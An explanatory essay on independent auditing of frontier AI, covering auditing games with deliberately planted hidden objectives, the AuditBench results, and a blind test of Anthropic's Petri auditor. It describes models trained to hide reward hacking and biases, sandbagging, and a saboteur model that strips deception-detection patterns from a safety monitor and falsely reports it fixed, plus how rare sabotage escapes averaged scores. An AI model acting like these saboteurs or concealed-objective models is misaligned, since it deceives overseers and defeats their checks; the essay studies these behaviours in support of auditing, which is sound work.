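In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an experiment known as an auditing game. They trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams succeeded.

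The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a model is scored. It produced dozens of odd habits. Anthropic mentions that the model put chocolate in every recipe and asked for tips. An auditor could easily notice the chocolate without working out the objective behind it.

Four teams are too few to measure how much any kind of access helps, and a team can't repeat the game once it knows the answer, but researchers can restart an AI auditor as often as they like. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same game to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine its internal activity. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. When the researchers ran many agents in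 parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. They had used this game while developing the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

The interpretability tools and the search of the training data were both key to winning. But when Anthropic later repeated a version of the game with NLAs, agents could succeed without the training data. So when a company withholds training data, access to the model's internal activity can sometimes make up for it. So far the evidence comes from one model with one planted motive.

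### Fifty-six models with secrets

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test, with 14 hidden behaviours. One was subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. The team used two methods to instil each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, which made 56 models.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The table gives some of the results.

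| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Make the model continue plain text | 58.0% |
| Make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Write the opening words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Push the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box methods. They get the model to write in an unusual format, where it may reveal things it has learned not to say as an assistant. In these versions, a helper model also supplied a wide range of prompts. For instance, when the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers had to write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the favouritism.

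White-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones. They raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on the easiest group of models, but on models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone.

These results weaken but don't refute the claim that auditors always need the weights. An auditor has to know how to use what it sees, and this agent often didn't. In one case, an interpretability tool pointed to features connected with programming competitions. The model secretly faked solutions to impossible programming problems, but the agent asked it generic questions about puzzles and missed the pattern. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to benefit more from such tools.

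The black-box tools also require more access than a customer normally gets. Somebody using a chat window can't write the start of the model's answer or switch off the chat format, so auditors without access to the weights still need the company to let them do these things.

Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game, by Taylor and colleagues, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that sandbagged, or deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. A model that hides an ability can give the same answers as one that lacks it, so auditors may be unable to tell the two apart from outputs alone.

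### What planted behaviours can show

When researchers plant a behaviour in a model, they know what an audit should find, so they can count how often a method misses it. Real audits have no such known answer. If an auditor with a certain kind of access keeps missing a planted behaviour, a clean report from that auditor is weak evidence that a real model has no similar behaviour.

Success at finding a planted behaviour is harder to interpret. Researchers plant the behaviour by briefly training the model on one narrow theme, which changes a small and fairly readable part of its internal activity. A tendency that emerged gradually throughout training might be more diffuse and harder to find. Bricken and colleagues likewise warn that artificial behaviours may not represent those in real models.

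The scoring in AuditBench was also lenient. The agent was told that there was something to find, and nine wrong guesses did not lower its score. In a real audit, nobody knows whether the model has a hidden behavior, and a report with nine false findings and one true one would be of limited use. The benchmark included no models without hidden behaviors, so it could not measure how often the agent would report one that wasn't there.

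### A blind test with innocent models

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests it with an automated auditor called Petri, which generates scenarios and runs them with the model. A researcher then studies the results. To find out whether this procedure would catch a model that was trying to harm the company, Treutlein and colleagues prepared three saboteur models and two harmless ones. One saboteur, told to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, removed the patterns the monitor used to detect deception and reported that the monitor was fixed.

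Petri produced about 2,100 conversations with each model. Sam Bowman, who plays the same role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to judge which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, which coin tosses would do one time in 32. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

Petri's summary report and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but they were hard to find among thousands of conversations. Suppose harmless oddities give two models an average score of 2 out of 10 for bad behaviour. If one of them also sabotages its work in five conversations out of 2,100 and scores 10 in each, its average rises by less than 0.02. Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

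The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, which made them easier to catch. But the harmless models behaved worse than the ones Anthropic sells, so the saboteurs stood out less. Bowman also works for Anthropic. The test is evidence that the company's procedure can catch a clumsy saboteur, but outsiders with less access might not have done as well.

Such an audit also cannot put an upper bound on how often a model misbehaves, as 300 tests without an error can for a diagnostic model. Petri is designed to elicit misbehavior, so its conversations are not a random sample of the model's work. Treutlein and colleagues say its scores are useful for comparing models but mean little in absolute terms.

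### Scores that depend on the auditor's set-up

Even comparisons require the auditor to keep the set-up fixed. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to measure how readily two models cheated on impossible programming tasks. A panel of three AI judges scored the cheating from 1 to 10, with about 20 conversations for each combination of auditor, target and set-up.

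When the researchers gave the auditing model an existing program to use as inspiration for its scenarios, one average score fell from 4.8 to 1.3, although the models under audit had not changed. Another average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1, again with the same models, when the auditing model received records of how the target had behaved in a related test. A description of that test, without any records, produced most of the rise. The researchers found no consistent effect for flattery or for obeying harmful instructions, so the problem may be worse for some behaviours than others.

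A company that chose the test set-up could get a reassuring score without falsifying anything. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures instead of just confirming the company's results. An auditor should also publish the set-up so that readers can tell whether two scores are comparable.

Slater and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as one of their auditing models, but its safeguards flagged some of the tests as a possible cybersecurity risk and blocked them. Auditors who rely on commercial models may therefore need special permission from the companies they audit.

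### From the model to the company

Brundage and colleagues describe several ways an accurate audit of a model could still give a misleading impression of the company behind it. The company may have a riskier model that it uses only internally. A model that behaves well in conversation may do damage once the company connects it to other software and lets it work for hours. The computers that store the weights may be insecure even if the public service is secure. Auditing should therefore cover the whole organisation, including its decisions about safety and its use of computing hardware.

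Miles Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of frontier AI. He and his co-authors propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Time | What auditors can see | Example of a conclusion | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks | Black-box access to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to bring out; differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
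| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access to important systems; samples of logs; safety documents; interviews with staff | The company's own tests are reproducible, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples; secret training; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | The company has carried out no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties |
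| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus inspections of hardware, unannounced visits and several independent teams | The company has kept to a limit on computing power, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating; compromised chips |

They suggest AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They roughly estimate that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought that AAL-2 would become feasible by the middle of the year, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027, the last two only with large investments. They count the research organisation METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. Some of the paper's co-authors work for METR and several other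 organisations that assess AI models, so they have an interest in the growth of auditing but also know its practical difficulties at first hand.

Auditors get white-box access only at AAL-3. The audits feasible at the start of 2026 were not rigorous by the 2024 paper's standard. Stephen Casper contributed to both papers, which are compatible if AAL-1 is only a starting point.

The levels differ as much in how far auditors trust the company as in technical access. At AAL-1, auditors largely accept what the company's staff tell them. At AAL-2, they base their conclusions on evidence they have gathered themselves, but still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. They would need that assumption even if they had the weights, because studying the models a company hands over reveals nothing about one it kept back. Finding a hidden model requires records of how the company used its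 chips, which might show that a large block of computing time is unaccounted for.

Auditors also need agreed criteria, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no sufficiently detailed set exists. They would have auditors measure companies against the companies' own safety policies, the law and industry practice. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published some initial best practices for outside assessments. According to Brundage and colleagues, the AI safety laws of California and New York leave out harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots, and the European Union's code of practice covers them only partly.

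### Protecting the weights

AI companies have a better reason to guard their models' weights than Draeger had to guard its breath tester's source code. A rival who copied that code would still have to build the device, whereas anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without the company's filters or monitoring. At least two frontier AI companies have already had research secrets stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues.

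One proposal is to borrow protections from other industries. Auditors could work on the company's premises or on devices that it monitors, and divide the audit so that no one person sees everything. They could also work as "clean teams", which in company mergers examine confidential information but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. Auditors who leaked secrets would face contractual and professional penalties. Privacy law would still limit access to some training data, and export controls could still prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information.

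Companies can also use security as an excuse to offer access that is useless in practice, as when Cybergenetics let people reading its DNA software take only handwritten notes. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to have enough computing power, suitable tools, prompt answers to their questions and a quick way to settle disputes. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they think the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

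Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret. If a company sees the questions, it can train its next model to answer them, and they lose their value as a test. One solution is a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that could run the auditor's tests on the company's model without showing either side the other's material. The non-profit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

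In a simpler arrangement, an AI company could run an auditor's program on the model's weights and return only the results, much as Amsterdam ran reporters' tests on its private records. The auditor would have to trust the company to run the program faithfully, unless the company also supplied a cryptographic proof that it had done so.

### Too little time, too few auditors

An audit that lasts a few weeks favours a company whose model has dangers that are hard to bring out. If auditors fail to get a model to plan a cyberattack in three weeks, a criminal group with better methods and six months might still succeed. In tests on planted behaviours, the AuditBench agent's success rate varied from 22.3% to 58% depending on its tools, although the behaviours were the same. An auditor who has no time to develop good tools will miss things that a better-equipped one would find.

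Contracts between companies and outside testers add to the uncertainty. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the testers publish. Sometimes even the testers' identity is secret. If a published summary doesn't mention biological weapons, a reader who hasn't seen the contract can't tell whether the testers found nothing, never looked, or weren't allowed to report what they found. OpenAI has published extracts from its agreements with testers, and the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of assessment organisations, has proposed standard terms.

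Qualified auditors are also scarce. Many experts in frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it, and former employees may struggle to sell private-company shares at short notice. Excluding all shareholders could leave too few auditors, so Brundage and colleagues would bar only lead auditors from holding such shares directly and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

Rules in other fields commonly treat an auditor as too dependent on a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of its income. Auditors of frontier AI companies would find this limit hard to meet because there are so few such companies. A firm that audited six of them for equal fees and did nothing else would get about 17% of its income from each. It would need other work to stay below the limit, or regulators would have to set a higher one.

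### Changes after the audit

A company can alter how its AI system behaves without changing the model's weights. It can rewrite the instructions that accompany every conversation, loosen a filter, connect the model to a new tool, or send some users' requests to a different model. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for the resulting gap between the audited system and the one in use. A similar gap opens when the lender's manager adds a margin to the cut-off after the auditor has left.

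Auditors would check each part of a company as often as it tends to change. They might examine its management and safety culture once or twice a year, review each major release or serious incident when it happens, and monitor the running service continuously and automatically. At AAL-2, they would also confirm that the model they tested is the one the company deployed.

It is difficult to decide which changes to an AI system should trigger a new review. An audit that lapsed with every new instruction or filter would hardly ever be valid, but if only a new model triggered a review, a company could add a powerful tool to an existing model without further checks. Financial auditors have accepted thresholds for how large an error must be to matter, but there is no such agreement on how much an AI system's abilities or behaviour must change to invalidate an earlier finding.

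### The American pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House that contained four commitments but no dates. On 3 December, the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying that the companies will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026.

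By the same date, the companies are to announce a timetable for technical safety controls. They promised to have minimum internal standards for these controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

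Hiring an auditor is a small part of what Brundage and colleagues propose. The listed commitments do not specify how much the auditor may see, which standards it should apply or whether it will publish anything. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract that gives the auditor access to its weights, logs and staff, or one that gives it little more than a customer's access.

The White House wants the controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which suggests that auditors need to see at least the logs of a model's actual work. Test conversations can show whether a model tends to do this, but auditors need the logs to find out whether it already has. In Brundage and colleagues' scheme, auditors see samples of those logs only at AAL-2 and above, and an AAL-2 audit takes months. An auditor hired on 31 December would have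 one month before the boards' committees are due to meet, so the first reviews will probably rest on a quick AAL-1 audit at most, or on the companies' own accounts.
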